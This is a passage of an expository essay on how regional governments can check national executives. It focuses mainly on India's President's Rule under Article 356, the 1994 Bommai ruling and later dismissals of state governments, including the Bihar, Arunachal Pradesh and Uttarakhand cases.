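# Regional governments as checks on national executives: India, Germany and the United Kingdom

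## How regional governments can check a national executive

Many countries have two layers of elected government. The national government handles defence, foreign affairs and the currency, while regional governments run much of everyday public life, such as schools, hospitals and, in many places, the police. India has states, Germany has sixteen Länder (singular Land), and the United Kingdom has elected governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The national executive, or the centre, is the prime minister or president and the ministries and forces they direct. Indians also call theirs the Union government.

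Regional governments have their own staff, money and legal powers, which they can use to obstruct a national executive. Their disputes are usually about taxes or hospital funding. These disputes matter more when an elected national government gradually weakens the courts, the press or the conduct of elections, which political scientists call democratic backsliding. Since the 1990s, most democracies that became autocracies have done so through backsliding rather than a coup, according to *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak, 2024). A leader who weakens democracy gradually needs the cooperation of judges, election officials and police officers, and in some countries many of them work for a regional government.

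### Federation and devolution

A federation is a state whose constitution gives regions powers that the national legislature cannot remove by ordinary law. The political scientist William Riker, quoted in Asya Magazinnik's lecture notes *Introduction to the American Political Process*, defined it as an arrangement in which each level of government makes the final decisions on some activities. The Center for the Study of Federalism adds that a federal system distributes power in a way that safeguards the existence of all its governments.

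Germany is a strong example. Soon after coming to power, the Nazi Party put the German states under central control, and the drafters of the postwar constitution, the Basic Law, had this in mind. As Kaufman and colleagues recount, they protected the federal structure with an "eternity clause", Article 79(3), which even a constitutional amendment cannot override.

Under devolution, a national parliament gives powers to regions by an ordinary act and can legally take them back. The UK Parliament set up the Scottish Parliament through the Scotland Act 1998. Because the UK Parliament can repeal any act, it could legally repeal that one, though any government in London would find this politically difficult.

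A German state can ask the constitutional court to strike down a federal law that takes away its powers. The Scottish government can challenge a UK minister's decision in court, but no British court can strike down an act of Parliament.

Federations also differ in how well they protect regional governments. India is a federation, but Article 356 of its constitution allows the Union government to suspend a state's elected government and rule the state directly, an arrangement known as President's Rule. A constitution can therefore guarantee a region's powers without guaranteeing that its elected politicians will stay in office to use them.

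### Four ways to obstruct the centre

The most formal check is a vote on national legislation. In Germany the governments of the Länder (states) vote in a federal chamber, the Bundesrat, and certain bills, called consent laws, cannot pass without its approval. A chancellor with a safe majority in the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber, can still lose such a bill if parties in opposition nationally govern enough of the Länder. The vote takes place before a law is enforced, and regional governments can trade their votes for changes to the text. This check applies only when the executive needs a new law.

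Regional governments can also refuse to administer a national measure, or delay doing so. Where regional civil servants process the forms, inspect the premises and keep the registers that a law requires, their ministers can decline to act, demand clarification, go to court or assign nobody to the job. James Madison, one of the drafters of the United States constitution, described this in *The Federalist 46* in January 1788. He wrote that a state that disliked a federal measure could refuse to cooperate with federal officers and pass laws to hinder them, and that several neighbouring states in agreement could raise obstructions which the federal government "would hardly be willing to encounter".

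In India, states outside the control of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) refused to implement the Citizenship Amendment Act of 2019, which eases the path to citizenship for migrants of several religions but not for Muslims. Kaufman and colleagues judge that opposition states slowed the Modi government's programme in this and other ways but could not block it.

Command of the police is the check with the most immediate physical effect. In India and Germany, most police officers answer to a regional minister. A national executive that wants them to break up a demonstration or arrest its organisers has to persuade that minister or send its own forces. Regional police can also protect people whom the national government would like to silence. In Venezuela in the early 2000s, President Hugo Chávez's government used the National Guard and friendly local forces to protect marches in his favour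 and control opposition marches, while opposition governors and mayors used their police to protect opposition marches and control those in favour of Chávez. Regional command kept any one politician from commanding all of these forces, though it did not make them impartial.

Finally, a regional government gives an opposition party an office, a budget and a platform. A party that has lost the national election can still employ advisers, fill public posts, attract press coverage, and build a record of governing for voters to judge. Madison expected Americans to stay attached to their states partly because the states would have more jobs and salaries to hand out. In Venezuela, the main challengers to Chávez in the presidential elections of 2000, 2006 and 2012 had all been elected governors of relatively wealthy states. All three lost, but they could not have built a base this way against the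 president's wishes before a reform that began in 1989, because until then presidents appointed the governors.

Regional checks mostly delay a national executive. In *Federalism for the Worst Case*, Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman (2020) concede that an anti-democratic executive with enough determination and enough support in the national legislature would probably get what it wanted in the end. They argue that regional control of policing, courts and elections slows this down, and that the delay may last until the opposition regroups or the leader loses an election. This modest claim is more believable than the claim that regions can hold out indefinitely.

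### How the centre responds

A national executive can dismiss a regional government. India's Article 356 is the best-known power of this kind, and Landau and colleagues report that Union governments have used it in almost every Indian state, often against their opponents. Dismissal quickly removes several obstacles at once, because the police, the civil service and the budget all pass to people chosen by the centre. But the same officers and clerks stay in their jobs, so dismissal succeeds only if they obey the people now in charge.

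Legal override leaves the regional government in place but removes or outranks its powers. The national legislature passes a law on a subject the region used to control, or changes the region's status. In 2019, for example, India's parliament turned the state of Jammu and Kashmir into territory ruled by the central government.

Financial pressure works more slowly. The central government can withhold grants or attach conditions to them, which hurts most where regions raise little tax themselves. Venezuelan states depended on the national government for almost all their revenue, and Chávez redirected funds towards social programmes and communal councils that his own government controlled. Landau and colleagues point out that a condition on money leaves a regional government with a choice, which a direct order does not. Based on American evidence, they think some regions would accept even a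 heavy loss of funds in a bitter enough dispute.

A national government may also control senior regional officials. India's Union government appoints the governor, the formal head of each state. Russia went much further in 2004, when Vladimir Putin's government abolished elections for regional executives and had the president nominate them. If a regional legislature repeatedly rejected his nominee, the president could dissolve it and make the appointment anyway. He could also remove governors for reasons as vague as "loss of trust", and governors could remove officials beneath them.

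The central government can also duplicate what a region has by building its own forces and offices alongside the region's. In 2000, Putin created federal districts, staffed them with presidential appointees and ran them in parallel with the elected regional governments. In an essay for Eurac Research, the American law professor James Gardner describes a similar method in ancient empires, which let local rulers and assemblies continue while a centrally appointed satrap or procurator, who could summon troops, held the real power.

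Duplication, unlike the other methods, does not require regional staff to cooperate, provided the central force is large enough to do the work itself. After dismissing a regional government, the centre still needs the region's police to turn up for work. After overriding a regional law, it needs regional officials to apply the new rule, and they can stall it as they can any other law. The obstacle to duplication has always been expense, since the centre has to recruit, train and pay a second set of staff.

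Gardner doubts that any of the checks would survive for long under a centre that had become fully authoritarian. He argues that such a government would not keep an independent second chamber, opposition parties or free courts, so a democratic region could only defy the centre, refuse to cooperate or, at the extreme, secede. Each would be riskier because nothing would restrain the centre's use of force. He compares the likely outcome to the slow strangulation of Hong Kong. His conclusion is uncertain because there are few modern examples and he draws partly on ancient and early modern empires. Gardner (2026) is more guarded in his later article, *Can Federalism Protect Subnational Liberal Democracy from Central Authoritarianism?*, writing that resistance may succeed in particular cases but that federalism "may offer little meaningful protection" over the long term.

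### When one party governs both levels

Regional powers check a national executive only if the politicians who hold them are willing to use them. A regional leader from the national executive's own party may depend on the party leadership for nomination, campaign money and promotion. Supporters who admire the national leader may also punish open dissent. So a region can have full legal control of its police and administration and still not resist the national executive.

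Kaufman and colleagues set two conditions for regional governments to slow a leader who is dismantling democracy. The regions need real authority over things like policing, courts, elections and public services, and enough of them must be in the hands of opposition parties or of ruling-party factions that do not depend on the leader. They put no number on "enough" because it varies with each country's rules for elections and lawmaking. The second condition can lapse quickly, as it did in India. The BJP governed five states in 2013, and by March 2018 it governed 21 of 29, alone or in coalition. It gained them mostly by winning elections or finding coalition partners, without amending the constitution and, in most of those states, without the use of President's Rule.

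Regional politicians in the ruling party sometimes defy the national leader. Some have their own following and ambitions, and a leader who becomes unpopular is easier to defy. Kaufman and colleagues expect such defiance to become rarer as politics polarises.

### Madison's argument and Riker's objection

Madison made the classic case for regional checks in *The Federalist 51* (February 1788), one of the newspaper essays that he and his allies published to win support for the new American constitution. He argued that the American people would first divide power between federal and state governments, then divide each government's share among separate branches. This would give their rights a "double security", because the "different governments will controul each other" and each would also control itself. He expected officials to defend the powers of their own office out of self-interest rather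 than good character, so that one official's ambition would hold back another's.

In *The Federalist 46*, written before modern political parties existed, Madison predicted that an ambitious federal government would alarm all the states and that they would join in opposing it. That prediction fails where one party governs the nation and most of its regions, because many of the officials whose ambition he counted on now advance by pleasing the party's leader.

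Riker objected in his 1964 book that the power that lets a region defy a bad national government also lets it defy a good one. In the United States, southern states used their autonomy to defend slavery and then racial segregation. Riker wrote that "if in the United States one disapproves of racism, one should disapprove of federalism", as quoted by Kaufman and colleagues. He argued that a federation protects the freedom of local majorities who disagree with the national one, whatever they may be doing to minorities. He also found that federations were not reliably free. In Magazinnik's summary, his counter-examples are Britain, which was free under a centralised government, and Brazil, where a federation coexisted with the dictatorship of Getúlio Vargas.

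Madison recognised part of this problem himself. In *The Federalist 51*, he warned that the smaller a self-governing territory is, the more easily a majority can oppress everyone else in it, and he named Rhode Island as a place where this would happen if it stood alone. His remedy was a large and varied republic in which no single majority could easily form. The two arguments are partly compatible, because regions can guard against an oppressive centre while a national government guards against oppressive regions, but strengthening one protection may weaken the other. Democracy Journal's *A New Progressive Federalism* partly answers Riker by arguing that racial minorities and dissenters who will never decide national policy can win power in states and cities, and have used it to protect themselves. This helps minorities concentrated enough to win locally, but does little for people who are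 outnumbered in their region as well as in the country.

Riker also had a rule for when regional autonomy is worth having, which Magazinnik gives as U + D + E ≤ 0. U is the benefit of having one rule everywhere, such as easier trade and simpler law enforcement. D is the cost of reaching decisions centrally, and E is the cost of enforcing them on a region that objects. Both are negative numbers. If the costs are at least as large as the benefit, the region should decide for itself. When enforcement becomes less costly, E moves towards zero and the case for leaving the region alone gets weaker. Madison's reasoning points the opposite way, since he held that the means of defence should match the danger of attack, and a centre that can easily enforce its will is more dangerous.

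### What the cases have to answer

Madison's confidence in the states ultimately rested on numbers. He estimated that no country could maintain a standing army larger than one hundredth of its population, which for the United States in 1788 meant 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. The states could oppose them with a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens, led by officers the states had appointed. Few people today would imagine the contest as a battle, but numbers also matter in ordinary government. A national executive with too few officials and police officers of its own has to rely on those of the regions, who can refuse to cooperate.

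National executives in India, Germany and the United Kingdom have pushed against regional governments, and some of those governments gave way while others held out. The difference may have been a court, a vote in a second chamber, the party in power in the region, or the centre's lack of people to do the work without regional help. Courts and votes could keep working as checks whatever the size of the executive's staff. A shortage of people would matter much less to an executive that used AI for work now done by officials and police, because it could duplicate a region's administration without hiring a second set of staff.

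## India: the dismissal of state governments and the Bommai ruling of 1994

President's Rule lets India's Union government replace a state's elected ministers with its own appointees. Union governments used this power freely for four decades, mostly against their opponents, until the Supreme Court limited it in 1994.

### How President's Rule works

Article 355 obliges the Union to protect every state against external aggression and internal disturbance, and to ensure that each state's government runs in accordance with the constitution. To that end, Article 356 allows the President of India to take over a state by proclamation after concluding, from a report by the state's governor "or otherwise", that its government cannot function in accordance with the constitution.

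The President is a ceremonial head of state who has to follow the cabinet's advice, so the prime minister and cabinet make the real decision. Justice B.P. Jeevan Reddy acknowledged this in *S.R. Bommai and Ors. v. Union of India and Ors* (1994), the Supreme Court of India's leading case on the power to dismiss state governments.

The Union government normally acts after receiving a report from the governor. Governors usually act on the advice of the elected ministers, but the Union government appoints them and can remove them. Jeevan Reddy described a governor who reports against his own ministers as wearing two hats, one as head of the state government and one as the holder of an independent office with a duty to defend the constitution. Sharma (2024), however, argues in *Modi's Nehru Jacket*, a comparison of President's Rule under two prime ministers, that governors have often acted as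 the centre's agents, and that the words "or otherwise" free the centre from needing a report.

Article 365 also allows the President to treat a state's failure to comply with a lawful Union direction as proof that its government cannot function constitutionally. A state that refuses to administer a national law, as opposition-run states did with the Citizenship Amendment Act, could in principle have its government dismissed.

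According to the text reproduced in the Indian Express' *Knowledge Nugget*, a guide for civil service candidates, a proclamation allows the President to assume any or all functions of the state government, transfer the state legislature's powers to Parliament, and suspend constitutional provisions about the state's institutions. In practice the chief minister, who heads the elected government, and the other ministers lose office at once. The governor runs the state for the Union, usually with retired civil servants as advisers. The Union can dissolve the state assembly, which leads to an election, or suspend it, in which case its members keep their seats and may return to work.

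Command of the police also passes to the Union, and officers take instructions from the governor's administration instead of a state minister. Justice P.B. Sawant, another judge in *Bommai*, thought that the President could legally take over some of a state government's functions and leave the rest to its ministers. On that reading, the Union could take over the police alone, though Sawant noted that no Union government had yet taken over only some of a state's functions.

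A proclamation lapses after two months unless both houses of Parliament approve it. Approval keeps it in force for six months, and Parliament can renew it every six months up to a total of three years. Since 1978 it can continue beyond one year only if a national emergency is in force and the Election Commission certifies that the state cannot hold elections. Parliament has amended the constitution to get round these limits, and it kept Punjab under President's Rule from 1987 to 1992, during an armed insurgency. Parliamentary approval is a weak check on a government that controls both houses. Approval matters more when the opposition has a majority in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, most of whose members represent the states.

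### From colonial law to Kerala

The constitution's drafters took the power to dismiss state governments from the Government of India Act 1935, under which Britain governed India in the last years before independence. Section 93 let the British governor of a province take over its administration when he decided that its government could no longer function under the Act. Jeevan Reddy pointed out that elected provincial ministers then held only a few powers, which the governor could take away. The drafters kept much of the wording but gave the power to the President, acting on the advice of an elected cabinet.

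Some members of the Constituent Assembly, which wrote the constitution, feared that the centre would abuse this power. B.R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, replied on 4 August 1949 that "every part of the Constitution" could be abused for political purposes (Singh 2016, *Article 356*). He hoped the power would remain a "dead letter", but Jeevan Reddy wrote in 1994 that it had become the "death-letter" of scores of state governments.

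The Union first used Article 356 in June 1951, in Punjab, where Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru's own Congress party governed with a clear majority. The chief minister was feuding with a rival in the party. According to *पंजाब में राष्ट्रपति शासन की कहानी*, a history of President's Rule in Punjab in the Hindi newspaper Jansatta, Nehru told the chief minister to resign, and the Union then ran the state for 302 days.

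In 1953 the central government took over the Patiala and East Punjab States Union, a northern state where a coalition that excluded Congress held a majority. An election tribunal had unseated nine legislators, including the chief minister. Sharma writes that the coalition had a replacement chief minister ready and that the governor favoured letting it continue, but the central government acted ten days before the assembly's next session. Ambedkar, by then out of government, condemned the decision in Parliament as a violent assault on the constitution.

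The dismissal of Kerala's government in 1959 was a more serious test, because the government had a secure majority. The Communist Party had won the state election of 1957, and E.M.S. Namboodiripad became chief minister. His government moved to control private schools, mobilised trade unions and farm cooperatives, created party-dominated bodies to settle disputes, and released party members from jail. Large protests followed. Sharma considers some of these measures controversial but finds that the government acted within its constitutional powers.

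The central Congress party told the governor that law and order had broken down, and the governor's report made the same claim. Nehru was reluctant at first and said he did not expect state governments to fall "except through democratic processes". His daughter Indira Gandhi, then president of the Congress party, told the President of India that central action was "long overdue". The President issued the proclamation within a week. Sharma lists Indira Gandhi's husband, Feroze Gandhi, among the critics who held that the state government had a right to serve its full term unless it resigned or lost a vote.

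The courts did not help the dismissed governments. In *K.K. Aboo v. Union of India*, the Kerala High Court refused to review proclamations of President's Rule in the state, on the ground that it was for Parliament to decide whether they were legal.

### The mass dismissals of 1977 and 1980

Indira Gandhi became prime minister in 1966, ruled under a national Emergency from 1975 to 1977, and lost the election that followed. The new Janata Party government under Morarji Desai dismissed nine Congress state governments together. Jansatta reports that it did so because it took the Congress defeat in the national election as proof that the state governments had lost the people's confidence. Several states went to the Supreme Court, which refused to stop the dismissals in *State of Rajasthan v. Union of India*.

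When Indira Gandhi returned to office in 1980 with a large majority, she dismissed nine opposition-run state governments in the same way. Punjab lost its government in both 1977 and 1980. The centre ruled the state for 51 days the first time and 110 days the second, until a state election was held.

Indians elect their state assemblies separately from the national parliament, and many vote for different parties in the two elections. Both prime ministers could argue that early elections let voters settle the matter, but if a national defeat were enough to end a state government, every new government in Delhi could call state elections while it was still popular. P.C. Alexander, Indira Gandhi's former principal secretary, said in 2005 that the country should not repeat the mistake made in 1977 and 1980. His remarks are in the Rajya Sabha's *Amendment to Article 356* (2005), a record of ministers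 answering questions in the upper house.

### How often Union governments have used the power

Indian governments have imposed President's Rule about 135 times since 1951, about 90 of them under Congress prime ministers, according to a Union government analysis reported in November 2026 by Dinamani, a Tamil newspaper.

| Prime minister | In office | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Jawaharlal Nehru | 1947–64 | 8 |
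| Lal Bahadur Shastri | 1964–66 | 1 |
| Indira Gandhi | 1966–77, 1980–84 | 50 |
| Morarji Desai | 1977–79 | 16 |
| Charan Singh | 1979–80 | 4 |
| Rajiv Gandhi | 1984–89 | 6 |
| V.P. Singh | 1989–90 | 2 |
| Chandra Shekhar | 1990–91 | 5 |
| P.V. Narasimha Rao | 1991–96 | 12 |
| H.D. Deve Gowda | 1996–97 | 1 |
| Atal Bihari Vajpayee | 1996, 1998–2004 | 6 |
| Manmohan Singh | 2004–14 | 13 |
| Narendra Modi | since 2014 | 10 |

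These entries add up to 134. Jagran's *सभी सरकारों ने इस्तेमाल किया अनुच्छेद 356*, a Hindi newspaper report with the same entries, attributes 17 uses to BJP-led governments, but the entries for Vajpayee and Modi add up to 16, so the missing case is probably one of theirs. Jagran credits the analysis to the Press Trust of India, a news agency, and The Tribune, a newspaper, rather than to the government.

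The figures came up in a dispute between the BJP and Congress. Modi had just published a newspaper article accusing past governments, without naming Congress, of repeatedly misusing Article 356. The New Indian reports that he had earlier used the figures 90 and 50 against Congress in the Rajya Sabha. On 26 November his health minister, J.P. Nadda, gave a speech accusing Congress of a history of misusing the constitution, according to IANS's *JP Nadda hits out at Congress on Samvidhan Gaurav Diwas* (2026). Indira Gandhi's total is by far the highest, but Desai used the power at more than twice her yearly rate, and his Janata Party included the BJP's forerunner.

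Other counts differ, even for the same year. Factly, an Indian data journalism site, obtained a figure of 115 uses through a right-to-information request in 2016, while The Sunday Guardian put the total at 126 that year. Sharma counts 121 between 1950 and 2024.

Part of the difference comes from union territories, which the centre administers more directly than states. Article 356 does not apply to them, but other laws allow a similar takeover, and the government's list includes those in Goa in 1964 and Puducherry in 2021. Researchers also divide long periods of central rule differently. The government's list has three entries for Jammu and Kashmir between June 2018 and the end of 2019, although central rule there was continuous.

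Some researchers may also count only part of a prime minister's record. Deccan Herald cites a book by the political scientist Bhagwan Dua that gives Desai nine uses of President's Rule rather than 16. Desai dismissed nine Congress governments together, so Dua's figure may omit the rest. Factly counts twelve states under President's Rule in all of 1977.

All of these totals include uses of the power that were not hostile dismissals. The centre used it in West Bengal in 1962 after the chief minister died, and in Punjab in 1966 while it was dividing the state. In many other cases a government had collapsed and no party could form another.

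The pace slowed after the 1990s. The four prime ministers in the table who first took office after Narasimha Rao account for 30 uses in about thirty years, or one a year, compared with an average of more than two a year before that. Rao's 12 uses fall on both sides of the *Bommai* ruling, and the judges counted more than 90 uses up to March 1994, so the total since the ruling is between 30 and 45.

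The ruling may not be the main reason for the decline in dismissals. Sharma points out that from 1994 to 2014 national governments depended on regional parties for their majorities, so dismissing the state governments of current or future partners would have risked losing support they needed.

### The Karnataka dismissal of 1989

S.R. Bommai was the Janata Dal chief minister of Karnataka, in southern India. When he enlarged his cabinet, some legislators who had hoped for posts turned against him. In April 1989 the governor received letters in which nineteen legislators withdrew their support, and on 19 April he reported this to the President.

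The next day seven of the nineteen wrote that they had been misled into signing and still supported Bommai. His cabinet called the assembly to meet on 27 April for a floor test, a vote in the legislature on whether a government has a majority. Bommai offered to hold it sooner. The governor instead sent the President a second report, and the President dismissed the government and dissolved the assembly. The Karnataka High Court rejected Bommai's challenge, and he appealed to the Supreme Court.

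The Supreme Court heard his appeal together with challenges from Nagaland, Meghalaya, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Himachal Pradesh. The nine judges wrote six opinions. They all accepted that courts could review a proclamation, but disagreed about how far. The rules that later courts have followed come mainly from the opinions of Sawant, writing also for Kuldip Singh, and Jeevan Reddy, writing also for S.C. Agrawal. S. Ratnavel Pandian agreed with most of their conclusions, which made a majority of five.

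### What the judges decided

Sawant read Article 356 narrowly. He wrote that the word "cannot" describes an impasse, so a problem that a state can fix does not justify a takeover by the centre. He also rejected the reasoning behind the dismissals of 1977 and 1980, holding that a state's ruling party did not give the centre grounds to dismiss its government by losing a national election, even overwhelmingly.

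The Union relied on Article 74(2), which stops courts from asking what advice ministers gave the President. The judges kept that rule but held that it did not cover the material behind the advice. Once a challenger makes a plausible case, the Union has to show the court that material, because nobody else has it. The court can then ask whether the material was relevant, whether a reasonable person could have drawn the same conclusion from it, and whether the government acted in good faith. Parliament's approval does not make an invalid proclamation valid.

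When judges review a proclamation, they do not decide whether the evidence was correct or strong enough. They can uphold it if some of the material behind it is relevant, even if the rest is not. The Union therefore has to give the court a credible reason, but does not have to persuade the judges that its decision was right.

The majority found that the Karnataka governor had failed even this test. He had not interviewed the legislators, and he had decided for himself that the first letters were genuine and that Bommai had pressured the seven who changed their minds. Sawant held that a governor who doubts a government's majority must let the assembly vote. If a rare event makes a vote impossible, the governor must record the reasons in writing. When a government loses its majority, the governor must also check whether another can be formed, including a minority government that the assembly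 would support.

In Nagaland the chief minister resigned after a party split, and a rival, Vamuzo, claimed enough support to replace him. The governor reported bribery and contacts between legislators and insurgents, and recommended President's Rule. Sawant held that the governor should have let Vamuzo try to prove his majority, even though the state had had at least eleven governments in twenty-five years.

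Meghalaya had held a floor test, but the speaker, who presides over the assembly, was leading the opposition and decided whose votes counted. He barred five of the governing coalition's legislators from voting. Four of them obtained orders from the Supreme Court and voted for the government, but he refused to count their votes and announced that the government had lost. The governor accepted this result, and the centre dismissed the government. Sawant found that the governor and the centre had both disregarded the court's orders.

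The judges also made dismissal easier to reverse. The President may suspend an assembly at once but may not dissolve it until both houses of Parliament have approved the proclamation. Sawant reasoned that Parliament's check would be worthless if the President could take an irreversible step before it voted. A court that strikes down the proclamation can restore the ministers and the assembly, even after Parliament has approved the takeover.

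Sawant and Jeevan Reddy disagreed about what happens when Parliament rejects a legally valid proclamation. Sawant thought the state would have to hold a new election. Jeevan Reddy held that the dismissed government returns to office, since otherwise the prime minister could remove a state government and not have to restore it after losing the vote in Parliament.

The judges endorsed much of the Sarkaria Commission's work. The commission, an official inquiry into relations between the Union and the states, had recommended that the Union use Article 356 very sparingly, warn a state first, and publish the facts behind each proclamation. The Home Ministry said in a written answer to the Lok Sabha, *Supreme Court Judgement on Article 356* (2005), that it had accepted most of the commission's recommendations on Article 356 but saw no need to amend the article. The home minister, Shivraj Patil,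 explained in the Rajya Sabha that a fixed rule against early dissolution could leave legislators free to sell their support while an assembly was suspended. The limits on dissolution therefore depend on judges continuing to follow *Bommai*.

### Why the court upheld the dismissals of 1992

On 6 December 1992 Hindu activists demolished the Babri Masjid, a mosque in Ayodhya, Uttar Pradesh, on a site many Hindus regard as the birthplace of the god Ram. Killings and riots followed in many parts of India. The BJP government of Uttar Pradesh resigned, and on 15 December Narasimha Rao's Congress government dismissed the BJP governments of Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Himachal Pradesh. All three still had majorities, so they would have survived a floor test.

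The court upheld these dismissals because it regarded secularism, meaning the state's equal treatment of all religions, as a basic feature of the constitution. It relied on several facts about the three governments. The BJP had campaigned on a promise to build a temple at the site, and ministers had urged people to go to Ayodhya and had given them a public send-off. Some ministers belonged to the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist organisation that the Union had just banned, and would have had to enforce the ban. Muslims had been attacked in at least two of the states.

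Sawant held that the President could consider what these facts suggested would happen next, as well as what had already happened. This gives the centre more room than the rest of his opinion does. It is easy to check whether a government has a majority, but a forecast that it will fail to protect a minority depends much more on who is making it. There is a good argument for the exception, since regional autonomy can shelter a local majority that is persecuting its neighbours, as Riker argued about the American South. But a hostile centre could make the same accusation without good evidence, and the court had said that it would not weigh the strength of the evidence.

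By 2005 the BJP's opponents were using the same principle against it. Members of the Rajya Sabha asked Patil whether he would impose President's Rule in Gujarat, a BJP-run state, over the anti-Muslim violence there. He accepted the principle but declined to say whether it applied to Gujarat.

### What the dismissed governments received

The court held that the proclamations in Karnataka, Meghalaya and Nagaland were unconstitutional, but it returned none of the three governments to office because each state had since elected a new assembly and had new ministers. It also ruled that everything done under President's Rule in those states was valid.

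The ruling came more than five and a half years after Nagaland's proclamation of August 1988, almost five years after Bommai's dismissal in Karnataka, and nearly two and a half years after the dismissal of Meghalaya's government. President's Rule in Karnataka had lasted about seven months, so a new government had been in office for more than four years when the court found that the centre had removed Bommai illegally.

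Sawant addressed this delay by holding that courts must, in appropriate cases, block a new election until they have ruled on the dismissal. Jeevan Reddy added that a court halting the dissolution of an assembly should decide the case within two or three months. A dismissed chief minister's chance of returning to office would therefore depend on how quickly a court acted.

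## India since 1994: when President's Rule was stopped and when it was not

After *Bommai*, a Union government that dismissed a state's ministers could expect a court to ask for its evidence. Union governments kept using Article 356, but most takeovers after 1994 came when state politics had left no working government. Elections produced no workable majority in Uttar Pradesh in 2002, Jammu and Kashmir in 2002 and 2015, Bihar in 2005 and Maharashtra in 2019. Coalitions broke up in Uttar Pradesh in 1995, Goa in 1999, Karnataka twice in 2007, Jammu and Kashmir in 2008 and 2018, Jharkhand in 2010 and 2013, and Maharashtra in 2014. Chief ministers resigned or died in Jharkhand in 2009, Andhra Pradesh in 2014, Jammu and Kashmir in 2016 and Manipur in 2025. In 1995 the Union government ran Bihar for a week so that Parliament could authorise the state's spending before the election results came in.

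The other cases were more hostile. In Gujarat in 1996, Goa in 2005, Nagaland in 2008 and Meghalaya in 2009, the centre removed a chief minister who had just won a confidence vote, because his opponents disputed the result. A floor test settles little if either side rejects how the speaker ran it. The centre also removed chief ministers in Bihar in 1999 and in Arunachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand in 2016.

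Five cases since 2005 show how much protection the ruling gave.

| Case | Who had a majority | Proclamation to ruling | What the courts did | What happened to the elected side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bihar, 2005 | Nobody at first; by May, probably Nitish Kumar's alliance | 7 months | Held the dissolution unconstitutional but did not restore the assembly | Kumar won a new election |
| Arunachal Pradesh, 2016 | Probably the rebels and the BJP | 5½ months | Set aside the governor's acts and restored the earlier position | The chief minister returned for three days |
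| Uttarakhand, 2016 | The Congress chief minister, after the speaker disqualified nine rebels | 25 days in the High Court, 45 in the Supreme Court | Ordered a floor test | The chief minister returned |
| Jammu and Kashmir, 2018 | Disputed | Almost 5 years | Did not review the proclamation; ordered elections | Voters elected a new assembly with fewer powers |
| Manipur, 2025 | The BJP | No ruling | Nothing | The BJP returned under a new chief minister |

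### Bihar, 2005

In Bihar's election of February 2005, no party or alliance won the 122 seats needed for a majority in the 243-seat assembly. The BJP and its ally Janata Dal (United), led by Nitish Kumar, had 92. The Rashtriya Janata Dal, which had governed the state and belonged to the Congress-led coalition in Delhi, had 75. The Lok Janshakti Party, with 29 seats, refused to support either side. On 7 March the central government imposed President's Rule and suspended the assembly. Shivraj Patil, the home minister, told the Rajya Sabha that he hoped the members would talk to each other and form a government, even a minority one.

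All 17 independents declared for Kumar in April, and small parties then brought his support to 115, according to the challengers' account in the Supreme Court of India's *Rameshwar Prasad & Ors. v. Union of India & Anr* (2006). In May about 22 of the Lok Janshakti Party's 29 members moved to merge with Kumar's party. Indian legislators usually lose their seats if they defect, but not if two-thirds of their party's members agree to a merger, and this group was large enough. The challengers put Kumar's total at more than 135.

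The governor reported on 21 May that Kumar's side was winning members over with "various allurements", and recommended a new election. The Union government received his report the next day, and the cabinet met at about 11 p.m. It faxed its advice to President A.P.J. Abdul Kalam, who was in Moscow. The fax reached him at 1.52 a.m. Indian time, and his approval came back two hours later. The *Bommai* rule against dissolving an assembly before both houses of Parliament approve the proclamation did not prevent this, because both had approved it in March, when the Union government was promising to let a state government form.

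On 7 October 2005 a majority of the judges held that the dissolution was unconstitutional. They did not strike down the original proclamation of 7 March, and they refused to bring the assembly back because voting for a new one would begin eleven days later. Sawant's opinion in *Bommai* allowed them to delay the election. They were already dealing with the case by 31 August, more than three weeks before the first formal notice of the election, but they let the vote go ahead.

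The court gave its full reasons in January 2006. The majority held that a governor cannot stop a party from forming a government merely because he suspects it gained its majority improperly. Justice K.G. Balakrishnan, in *Rameshwar Prasad & Ors Versus Union of India & Anr*, disagreed that the dissolution was unconstitutional. The constitution protects governors from having to answer in court, so the judges did not summon this one, but they required the Union to defend the decision it had based on his report. Kumar had won the election in November 2005 and become chief minister.

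### Arunachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand, 2016

In Arunachal Pradesh, in the far north-east, 21 of the 47 Congress legislators rebelled against their party's chief minister, Nabam Tuki, according to DeshGujarat's *Supreme Court quashes Arunachal Pradesh Governor's order* (2016). The 13 members from outside Congress, 11 from the BJP and two independents, wrote to the governor on 19 November 2015 to complain, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *President's Rule*. Together with the rebels, they made up 34 of the assembly's 60 members, so Tuki had probably lost his majority.

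The governor, J.P. Rajkhowa, brought the assembly's next session forward by a month without the ministers' advice and directed how it should proceed, although he could have pressed Tuki to hold a floor test. The rebels and the BJP met away from the assembly building, removed the speaker and voted Tuki out. The centre imposed President's Rule on 26 January 2016 and lifted it on 19 February, before Parliament had met to consider the proclamation. A rebel, Kalikho Pul, became chief minister with BJP support.

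On 13 July five Supreme Court judges unanimously cancelled the governor's change to the session and everything the assembly had done as a result. The Hindu reported that their order to return to the position of 15 December 2015 removed Pul and allowed Tuki to return to office. Tuki did so but could not win back enough legislators, and he resigned on 16 July. Pema Khandu, one of the former rebels, replaced him and by the end of the year had taken most of the Congress members into the BJP.

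Congress won 32 of 70 seats in the state of Uttarakhand in 2012, and Harish Rawat's Congress government relied on five other members for its majority, according to Scroll.in. In March 2016 rebels in his party claimed that the government had passed a spending bill without a majority, according to PRS Legislative Research's *In SC's order on Maharashtra floor test, mention of several sordid episodes*. Rawat was due to face a confidence vote on 28 March, but the central government imposed President's Rule the day before.

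Uttarakhand's High Court struck down the proclamation on 21 April, restored Rawat and gave him until 29 April to prove his majority, according to Rediff's *Uttarakhand HC quashes President's Rule, orders floor test on April 29* (2016). Bar and Bench's *Read Uttarakhand High Court's judgment* quotes the judges asking whether the centre could "get rid of State Governments" that voters had elected. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling within a day, which brought back President's Rule, and later cancelled the 29 April vote.

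The Supreme Court then ordered its own vote for 10 May, with officials observing and the nine disqualified rebels excluded. Rawat won 33 of the 61 votes, according to SCC Online's *Floor test puts an end to the Uttarakhand Assembly crisis* (2016). The next day the court allowed the Union to withdraw President's Rule, and Rawat returned to office.

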